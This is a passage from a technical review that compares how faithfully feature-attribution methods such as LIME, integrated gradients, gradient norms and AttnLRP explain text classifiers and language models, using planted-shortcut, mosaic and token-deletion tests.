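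LIME's average rose from .68 with 100 samples to .82 with 1,000, and using 3,000 added only another .01. It usually did better when it replaced words with the unknown token, as in the table, than with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because their fine-tuning data contained unknown tokens but no mask tokens. LIME's weakness is clearer from its mean rank than from its precision. For the token-in-context shortcut on IMDB, LIME with 3,000 samples had a precision of .77, but a reader would have had to go down to rank 97 on average to find both tokens. The gradient's norm had a mean rank of 2, the best possible.

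The gradient methods ranked in almost the opposite order on the LSTM. Gradient times input scored 1.00 on the single-token shortcut in all three datasets, but only .35 on the token-in-context shortcut in IMDB. The L2 norm scored between .50 and .56 on all the two-token shortcuts, and only .37 on the single-token shortcut in the toxicity data. A developer who chose a method by its single-token results on the LSTM would have picked one of the worst for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, but they didn't test this.

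### From 768 slopes to one score

The two gradient rows in the table start from exactly the same slopes. They differ only in how they turn the 768 slopes for a token into one number. If $g_k$ is the slope for entry $k$ of the embedding $e$, and $d$ is the number of entries, the usual options are

$$L_1 = \sum_k |g_k|, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k g_k, \qquad \text{dot product} = \sum_k g_k e_k$$

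The dot product is gradient times input. Two tokens with four-number embeddings are enough to show how the options can disagree:

| Slopes | Embedding | L1 norm | L2 norm | Mean | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −3, 1, −1) | (1, 2, 1, 0) | 8 | 4.5 | 0 | −2 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The output is far more sensitive to the first token's embedding, and both norms rank that token first. The mean and the dot product rank it last because its slopes partly or wholly cancel.

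In the BERT results, replacing the gradient's norm with its mean lowered the average precision from .98 to .42. Switching to a different method lowered it less, to .83 for LIME at 3,000 samples and .65 for IG with the mask baseline. Yet papers have often treated the way a token's gradient is reduced to a single score as a detail. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists the sum of the slopes, which ranks tokens exactly as the mean does, among the common choices. Pezeshkpour and others (2021) used the mean when they looked for planted single tokens in SST2, and ranked the right token first only 12 to 13 per cent of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this to the mean, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the mean scored .41 in their own test of the same kind.

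A score of .41 is odd because layer normalisation should make this mean zero for every token, apart from rounding errors. These errors tend to be larger where the gradients are larger, and their signs are close to random. The planted token would then come first about half the time and last about half the time, giving a precision somewhat below .50 and a mean rank near the middle of the list. The mean rank of 12 on SST2 is consistent with this.

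The signs also seem to explain much of gradient times input's poor result, because the method often gave the planted token a large score with the wrong sign. On the single-token shortcut in SST2, it ranked the planted token first in 29 per cent of sentences, but the token's mean rank was 17. The average rank in the other 71 per cent must therefore have been between 23 and 24, which is close to last in sentences of this length.

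That mistake can't happen with a norm because a norm has no sign, so some of the norm's advantage may come from this and not from leaving out the embedding. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) describes a variant that would help separate the two explanations. It multiplies each slope by its embedding entry, as gradient times input does, but then takes the L2 norm of the products instead of adding them. Bastings and colleagues didn't include this variant.

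Pezeshkpour and others had objected that a norm is unsuitable because it is always positive. Bastings and colleagues reply that it was the most useful score for finding shortcuts in BERT. The objection is weak for that purpose, because a developer who notices a strange token at the top of the list can look up which label it usually accompanies. But the objection matters more for an ordinary review that calls a film "funny but dull". Both adjectives may have large gradients, and a reader can't tell from the norms which one pushed the prediction towards positive. The norms also don't sum to the output, so they can't be used to divide a prediction among the words.

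### Textual mosaics and gendered sentences

A test that depends on signs gives a different winner. Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, join sentences from different classes into what they call a textual mosaic. A mosaic might contain two positive and two negative film reviews in random order. When a method explains the positive class, its positive scores should fall on the positive reviews and its negative scores on the negative ones. The measure is

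$$\frac{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{other}}}{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{other}} + P_{\text{other}} + N_{\text{target}}}$$

where $P$ is the total of the positive scores in the target or the other sentences, and $N$ is the size of the total of the negative scores. Each sentence's totals are first divided by its length. For two sentences of equal length, suppose the scores in the target sentence total 3 and −1 and those in the other total 1 and −2. The result is 5/7, or .71. Random scores give about .50.

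Mariotti and colleagues used DistilBERT classifiers and built the mosaics from sentences the classifiers had labelled correctly. IG, with the unknown token as its baseline, averaged .918 on SST-2, .830 on IMDB and .943 on tweets labelled with six emotions. LIME scored .902, .852 and .845 on the same datasets. Gradient times input, DeepLIFT and the plain gradient stayed close to .50. When the model's weights were random, IG's average on SST-2 fell from .91 to about .51.

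In this study, the plain gradient is the mean of the slopes, which also did badly in the shortcut test. Mariotti and colleagues chose the mean because it can be negative. The norm is never negative, so it would have reduced the measure to the share of the scores that falls on the target sentences. That share would be about .50 whenever both classes contain equally strong words, even if the norm had picked out all the right words.

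The two studies therefore conflict less than their recommendations suggest. Both found that gradient times input works poorly on BERT-like models, that IG does better with a suitable token as the baseline, and that LIME is fairly reliable. Only the shortcut study tested the norm. The tests are also scored differently. A shortcut test counts only the one or two highest-scoring tokens, so a single misplaced score is a failure. In a mosaic, errors on individual words can average out over a sentence. Mariotti and colleagues tried five special tokens as baselines in their mosaics, including padding, and IG performed well with all of them.

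The correct attribution is less certain in a mosaic than in a text with a planted token. As Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge, a positive review can contain criticism, so the test will penalize a method that correctly gives the critical words negative scores.

IG also beat the other methods on every version of BERT in *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tunes BERT to classify sentences by grammatical gender. Each sentence has a female, a male and a non-binary version, which differ only in words such as "she", "he" and "they", and occasional verb forms. Methods are scored by the share of their total attribution that falls on the gendered words. But when only the words for a sentence's subject changed, most methods put less than a quarter of the total on the right words. Gradient times input did well only on a small network with one attention layer, trained from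 scratch.

Wilming and colleagues define the correct attribution from the data rather than from what the model uses. If BERT had learned in pretraining to associate kitchens with women and still relied on this association, a faithful attribution would highlight "kitchen" and score lower for it. Low scores could therefore reflect the model's reliance on such associations as well as errors in the attribution methods.

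### Newer and larger models

The recommendation to use the gradient's norm applies to BERT but not to newer language models. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested models from three families on subject-verb agreement. The model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", and a correct attribution gives a high score to the verb's subject, here "keys". The attributions explain the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. The table shows how often part of the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens. The last two columns give results for the propagation methods that repair the backward pass through attention and normalisation.

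| Model | Random | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Ali and colleagues' rules | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | .080 | .775 | .292 | .688 | .775 |
| BERT-large | .080 | .555 | .212 | .560 | .641 |
| GPT-2 small | .277 | .592 | .262 | .738 | .705 |
| GPT-2 XL | .277 | .579 | .321 | .823 | .779 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | .241 | .283 | .365 | .690 | .884 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | .241 | .275 | .377 | .747 | .885 |

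On BERT-base, the norm again beat gradient times input by a wide margin, now on natural text without planted tokens. On the Llama models, the norm was barely better than random scores, and gradient times input was only slightly better than the norm. Someone debugging a Llama model would do much better with AttnLRP, which takes about as much compute. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why the ranking differs so much between model families.

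Their known answer depends on grammar and an automatic parser, which sometimes makes mistakes. There is also no check, as there is for planted tokens, that the model used the subject rather than, say, another plural word nearby. But such errors would affect all the methods, so they can hardly explain a gap as large as .283 against .884.

Arras and colleagues left out IG because it requires choosing a baseline, and in normal use there is no known answer to guide the choice. Two other studies tested IG on generative models. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted one actor's name only in positive IMDB reviews and another's only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. They criticise earlier planted tests for using extreme shortcuts, so they made theirs rare. With the names in 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, putting the negative-review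 actor into positive reviews cut accuracy on those reviews from 84 to 54 per cent.

Eshuijs and colleagues then compared the scores for the bad actor's name with those for random names in the same reviews. This control is useful because a method might give high scores to all names. LIME and their own method, which traces the output of selected attention heads back to the tokens, both separated the two groups better than IG did. They used the absolute values of the scores, so the results don't show whether IG got the direction right, and they didn't test the gradient's norm.

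IG did even worse in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). Each input joins part of a story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question. The measure subtracts the attribution on the story from the attribution on the relevant science words. IG's scores on GPT-J, LLaMA, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 were all negative, between −0.28 and −0.41.

These figures are weak evidence. The measure doesn't correct for length, so a method that spread its scores evenly would also get a negative result whenever the story had more words than the relevant evidence. Pramanik and colleagues' own method got results as high as 5.10. But its scores are never negative, and they say they scale them to sum to 1, so the result shouldn't exceed 1.

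### Rules, random labels and missing words

Bastings and colleagues tested only English texts, two-class tasks and shortcuts made of particular words. Even a heat map that highlights exactly the right tokens can fail to show the rule that connects them to the label. If the order of #0 and #1 decides the label, the map can look the same as it would if the model only needed both tokens to be present. To find out whether order matters, a developer would have to swap the tokens and run the model again.

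All their figures also come from one training run for each model, so small differences between methods may not be repeatable. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a more recent encoder, ten times each on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. The models could only guess on new sequences, so no position or token should have ranked first more often than another. But the distributions of top-ranked tokens were far from uniform, and they varied between runs by more than chance would explain.

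On ModernBERT, the plain gradient very often ranked the first position highest. IG spread its top scores more evenly over the positions but tended to rank full stops above commas. A planted-shortcut test can't reveal this kind of false positive, because every text in it contains something to find. The attribution methods may not cause all of these biases, since a network trained on random labels still computes a function and may really respond more to the first position. Kamp and colleagues attribute the biases to the method, the model and the random seed together.

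Planted tokens also test only whether a method detects something that is present. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared pairs of texts that differed by an inserted or deleted piece of sentiment. It scored features that a separate network had extracted from a language model's internal values, not input tokens. On a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect, attributions scored .792 at locating the insertions but only .520 at locating the deletions. The difficulty is more basic for input tokens, because if a classifier labels a review negative for its lack of praise, there is no token to highlight for the missing praise.

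## Tests that remove tokens

Deletion tests work on any classifier and any text, whereas planted shortcuts provide a known answer but require retraining the model on altered texts. If the tokens an attribution ranks highest are the ones the model relies on, removing them should change the output more than removing other tokens.

### From a ranking to a score

A typical deletion test has five steps:

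1. Rank the tokens from the highest attribution score to the lowest.
2. Remove the top token, either by cutting it out or by putting a neutral token, such as the mask token, in its place.
3. Run the model again and record the probability of the class it first predicted.
4. Continue down the ranking until no tokens are left.
5. Do the same with the tokens in random order and compare the two curves.

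DeYoung and others (2020) made two summary measures standard with their ERASER benchmark. Let $r_k$ be the $k$ highest-scored tokens of a text $x$, and let $p$ be the probability of the predicted class. In the form that *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r_k)$$

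where $x \setminus r_k$ is the text without its top tokens. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. The area under the curve covers the whole ranking. If $p_k$ is the probability after removing $k$ of the $n$ tokens, the area is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1} + p_k}{2}$$

A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area is better.

The toy classifier from the beginning gave "a warm and funny film" a logit of 3.0, of which 1.6 came from "funny", 1.2 from "warm" and 0.1 from "film". These are the probabilities as the five words disappear in a correct order, in a poor order, and on average over all possible orders:

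| Order of removal | 0 removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny, warm, film, a, and | .953 | .802 | .550 | .525 | .525 | .525 | .628 |
| a, film, warm, funny, and | .953 | .953 | .948 | .846 | .525 | .525 | .802 |
| Average over all orders | .953 | .903 | .835 | .750 | .646 | .525 | .774 |

With $k = 2$, the correct ranking has a comprehensiveness of .953 − .550 = .403. Keeping only "funny" and "warm" gives a probability of .948, so the ranking's sufficiency is .953 − .948 = .005. The poor ranking has a comprehensiveness of .005 and a sufficiency of .403. Its area of .802 is hard to judge alone, but comparison with the random average shows that the ranking is worse than no attribution at all.

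Published figures often aren't comparable because researchers define the measures differently. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the fall in probability by the original probability, which would turn .403 into .423. Other papers average over several values of $k$, or count how often the predicted label changes.

### An early result in favour of gradients

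*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared explanation methods on BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network. The models classified tweets and film reviews by sentiment, and pairs of sentences by whether the first implies or contradicts the second (the e-SNLI dataset). The study used five copies of each model, trained from different random seeds.

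Their overall score averages five properties. The first is faithfulness, which they tested by masking from 0 to 100 per cent of the tokens, in steps of 10, in order of score. The second is agreement with the words that human annotators marked as important, and the third is how well the token scores predict the model's confidence. The fourth is whether explanations differ more between copies of a model when their internal activations differ more, and the fifth is the same test between texts.

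Gradient methods came first or second in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The table gives the results for BERT. Each cell shows the average over the five properties (higher is better), followed by the area under the performance curve in the masking test (lower is better).

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .201 / 56.1 | .517 / 49.3 | .185 / 56.5 |
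| LIME | .809 / 48.1 | .604 / 59.0 | .553 / 42.2 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | .781 / 38.0 | .687 / 49.1 | .696 / 39.3 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | .796 / 37.1 | .676 / 50.2 | .754 / 37.0 |
| Gradient times input, mean | .364 / 57.0 | .432 / 64.5 | .307 / 55.5 |

Methods can rank differently on the two figures in a cell. LIME had the best average on e-SNLI despite a clearly worse masking result than the gradient methods, because it did well on other measures, such as predicting the model's confidence. On film reviews, the gradient methods had the highest averages but did no better than random order in the masking test. That test had only 199 reviews, averaging 835 tokens, and the gradient results varied by about 9 points between copies of the model.

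The last two rows help explain why the norm found planted shortcuts so much better than the dot product did. Both multiply each slope by its embedding entry. Taking the L2 norm of the products works well, but taking their mean, which ranks tokens exactly as the dot product does, is about as bad as random order or worse. Multiplying by the embedding is therefore harmless here, and the mean's poor results come from adding products with opposite signs.

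Atanasova and colleagues suggest instead that averaging so many numbers smooths out the differences. But on e-SNLI the plain gradient scored almost as well with the mean (.772) as with the norm (.781). Presumably their software took absolute values of the slopes before averaging, because BERT's layer normalisation would otherwise make the mean zero for every token.

Their conclusion that gradient-based explanations are best doesn't extend to IG, which they left out.

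### Lost evidence or strange input

A text with half its words masked is unlike anything in a classifier's training data. When the output falls, the model may have lost the evidence it was using, or it may be responding erratically to an unfamiliar input. As an extreme case, suppose a classifier returned 0.5 for any text containing a mask token. Every ranking of the words in "a warm and funny film" would then have a comprehensiveness of .453, higher than the .403 that the correct ranking gets with the ordinary classifier.

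Comparing the ranking with a random order exposes this extreme case, since removing random tokens would do equally well. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, found something close to it when they removed steps from language models' written reasoning instead of tokens from a text. On one set of commonsense questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a comprehensiveness of .95, but the chosen steps beat random ones only 19 per cent of the time.

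The comparison doesn't completely solve the problem, because deleting the same number of tokens can leave text that is more or less unfamiliar to the model. Deleting articles and prepositions leaves something like a headline, while deleting adjectives may leave a normal sentence. That difference could raise or lower a ranking's score even if the ranking is no better or worse at identifying the tokens the model relied on.

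One reply is to retrain the model. In Remove and Retrain (Hooker et al., 2019), researchers remove the top-scored features from every training and test example, train a new model on what is left, and measure its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on examples with gaps, a drop in accuracy should mean that information was lost. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses this test for image classifiers, and the paper's variant of IG did best on a set of small photographs.

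But retraining can penalise a correct attribution. If the original classifier relied only on "funny", an accurate method would select "funny" for removal, and the new classifier could learn to use "warm" instead with little loss of accuracy. The positions of the missing features may also reveal the label, because an attribution depends on the predicted class. *Spectral Integrated Gradients* adds a separate test designed to limit this leakage.

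Researchers can also fine-tune the original model to handle inputs with parts removed, as F-Fidelity does (Zheng and others, 2025). Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests the fine-tuned model rather than the model in use, which an auditor has to assess. Fine-tuning also takes hours for each combination of model and dataset.

Transformers can be tested without replacement tokens. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, blocks the removed image patches inside the attention computation, so the rest of the network never receives them. The same could be done with text tokens, although the remaining words would still form an unusual text.

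### Requiring the model to know the gaps

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build familiarity with gaps into the definition of faithfulness. They work at Guide Labs, a company that trains models designed to be interpretable. Under their definition an attribution must meet two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict how much the output changes after an intervention, such as masking a token, to within a stated tolerance.
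- Validity: the model's training included inputs altered in that way.

They argue that perturbation methods such as SHAP fail the validity condition because ordinary models never learn what an absent token means. Gradient methods, in which they include IG, fail the agreement condition because gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, while people want to know the effect of removing a word.

Their own model, Steerling-8B, meets the validity condition because it is trained to restore masked tokens, with anywhere from none to all of the tokens masked. A token's attribution is the drop in the output's logit when a mask replaces that token.

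The argument about agreement holds for the plain gradient but not always for IG. In an additive model, IG's score for a word equals the effect of resetting that word to its baseline. IG has a different validity problem, because training with masks exposes the model to a mask baseline but not to the blended embeddings on the path between the masks and the words.

Even when a model handles masked inputs well, the experimenter still has to choose which tokens to mask. Masking one token at a time misses redundant words, because the model can use the remaining ones instead. In a deletion test, a good ranking can remove every opinion from a long review and leave everything else intact, an input that a model trained on random masks will rarely have seen.

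### Keeping the same amount of text

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, start from a softer kind of test by Zhao and Shan (2024). Instead of removing a fixed number of tokens, it scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, then keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and sets it to zero otherwise. The test measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token move, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

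$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

$H_{\text{keep}}$ is the distance when high-scored tokens tend to be kept, $H_{\text{remove}}$ is the distance when they tend to be removed, and $H_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero. Higher is better for both measures, unlike ordinary sufficiency.

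Soft sufficiency is flawed because a method that assigns higher scores overall keeps more of the text. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept about 80 words and IG about 18, so random scores got a soft sufficiency of .132 and IG only .089.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$:

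$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, five tokens with scores of .64, .36, .16, .04 and 0 have an average of .24. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the scores become .8, .6, .4, .2 and 0, which raises the average to .4 without changing the order. The researchers repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from .05 to .95 and take the area under the curve. On the same film reviews, IG then got .585 and random token scores got .551.

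The Grad-ELLM paper tested three models on sentiment, reading comprehension and open-ended writing. The table averages five datasets and includes the paper's own method, which combines gradients with attention.

| Measure and model | Random | Gradient | Gradient times input | IG | Attention | Grad-ELLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, Llama 8B | .427 | .500 | .504 | .504 | .493 | .487 |
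| Sufficiency, Mistral 7B | .365 | .467 | .467 | .458 | .461 | .454 |
| Sufficiency, Llama 70B | .510 | .603 | .595 | .601 | .619 | .593 |
| Comprehensiveness, Llama 8B | .779 | .878 | .878 | .864 | .768 | .919 |
| Comprehensiveness, Mistral 7B | .499 | .490 | .493 | .499 | .507 | .520 |
| Comprehensiveness, Llama 70B | .377 | .385 | .372 | .366 | .416 | .420 |

Every method beat random scores on sufficiency, but on comprehensiveness IG only tied with random scores on Mistral and fell below them on the largest Llama. Ordinary deletion showed a similar split on film reviews with Llama 8B. The original label came back sooner when IG's top words were restored first than when words were restored in random order, but deleting IG's top words first changed the label slightly less often than deleting words in random order. IG's highest scores thus seem to mark some useful words without covering most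 of the evidence.

The large comprehensiveness averages for Llama 8B come mainly from BoolQ, the reading-comprehension task, where values run from about 1.6 to 2.4. No value on any other dataset exceeds .82. Without BoolQ, attention has the highest average (.567) instead of Grad-ELLM (.550), followed by gradient times input (.549), IG (.542) and random scores (.502).

IG's results may also have been worse because Huang and Chan used 16 steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. Even with so few steps, IG took 6.5 seconds per film review on Llama 8B, ten times as long as gradient times input, and its results were no better on average. The test still sets embeddings to zero, so it controls how much text remains but not how unusual the resulting input is for the model.

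### When the removal method changes the ranking

Basu and Chakraborty looked directly at whether the way of removing tokens changes the verdict. They keep the top-scored 20 per cent of tokens and remove the rest, either by deletion or by what they call retrieval infill, which fills the gaps with tokens from other texts after excluding words that indicate a label. They then calculate how much of the prediction survives:

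$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of .78 and an empty text .50, a difference of .28. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is .72, which is .22 above the empty text, so retention is .22/.28, or .79. Filling the gaps with random words lowers the score to .61 and retention to .39. The win rate is the share of 50 random token sets of the same size that the chosen tokens beat. It is 92 per cent under deletion and 68 per cent with infill.

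They tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 texts from each of four English datasets. Switching from deletion to infill moved attention across their 55 per cent threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 combinations. It could also change which method won:

| Model and data | Removal | Attention win rate | Gradient win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
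| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI | Deletion | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI | Infill | 42.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 (100 texts) | Deletion | 59.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 (100 texts) | Unknown token | 12.9% | 22.0% |

Basu and Chakraborty sensibly recommend reporting results from at least two ways of removing tokens and treating the difference between them as uncertainty, although two methods can agree because they share a bias. On e-SNLI, the attention win rate for a Qwen model was 77.3 per cent under deletion and 77.5 per cent with infill. This agreement is much stronger evidence than either figure alone.

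Under deletion, the gradient's win rate was below 50 per cent in 14 of the 28 combinations, compared with 4 for attention. In several film reviews it ranked "a" first and gave little weight to the adjectives. Arras and colleagues likewise found that the gradient's norm was barely better than random on Llama models. But some of the models' accuracy was close to chance. With the standard prompt, GPT-2 classified only 52 per cent of the SST-2 sentences correctly, and on e-SNLI its gradient win rate ranged from 15 to 69 per cent depending on the wording of the prompt.

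The researchers left IG out for the larger language models because it needed too much memory. They did test it on BERT-base. These figures appear to be average retention, so higher is better:

| Method | SST-2 | e-SNLI | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | .617 | .450 | .182 |
| IG | .492 | .406 | .149 |
| Attention | .398 | .352 | .385 |
| Gradient | .394 | .383 | .519 |

IG came second on the two sets of short texts and last on the long reviews, where the gradient was far ahead. Atanasova and colleagues had found almost the opposite pattern for the gradient, which clearly beat LIME on e-SNLI but only matched random order on long reviews. One difference is that Atanasova and colleagues removed the top tokens first, while Basu and Chakraborty kept them and removed the others.

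Basu and Chakraborty also report that IG's retention was not significantly better than random on any text in these three datasets. This is weaker evidence against IG than it seems. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If their correction for multiple tests covers all 500 texts, at least 50 must reach that value before any counts as significant, so IG could have beaten every random set on 49 texts and still had no significant results.

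How well IG does varies even more outside text classification. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) places IG among the most reliable methods for two transformers that recommend items from a user's history. Its faithfulness correlation was always below −.9, on a scale where −1 is best. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports correlations between −.05 and .08 for IG on image classifiers, where higher is better, and similar values for gradient times input. Both the tests and the models differ, so we can't conclude from these figures that IG works better for recommendations than for images.

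None of the text benchmarks described here included AttnLRP or GIM, which did much better than IG in Edin and colleagues' deletion tests.

### Deletion results and human judgement

If attributions that resemble human explanations also did well in deletion tests, researchers could use annotated texts as an easier substitute for those tests. Basu and Chakraborty checked this on e-SNLI, a dataset in which annotators marked the words that justify each label. For three language models, they measured the overlap between each method's top tokens and the marked words, then correlated it with the win rate. The correlations were all between −.04 and .04. The samples were too small to rule out a weak correlation, below about .14, but a stronger one would probably have shown up.

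This limits what Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, can establish about faithfulness. They compared six methods, not including IG, on film reviews and tweets. The five encoders they used ranged from TinyBERT, with 14.5 million parameters, to a large version of DeBERTa. Three machine-learning experts ranked the important words in 100 texts from each dataset. On film reviews with BERT-base, agreement with the experts was .70 for LIME and .07 for gradient times input. With DeBERTa, the figures were .97 and .31.

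Gradient times input also does poorly on BERT in tests that don't rely on human opinion, so its low score here may well reflect a real fault. LIME's .97 is harder to interpret, because it could reflect plausibility instead of faithfulness.

Mersha and colleagues also measured robustness to small changes in the text, contrast between classes, and consistency between copies of a model, but not the effect of removing top-scored tokens. Attention weights, displayed as an explanation, scored .9999 for consistency on every model and dataset, but their agreement with the experts was usually the lowest of the six. The consistency score is the correlation between differences in explanations and differences in attention weights, so it will be close to 1 when the explanation consists of attention weights, whether or not the model relies on the highlighted words.
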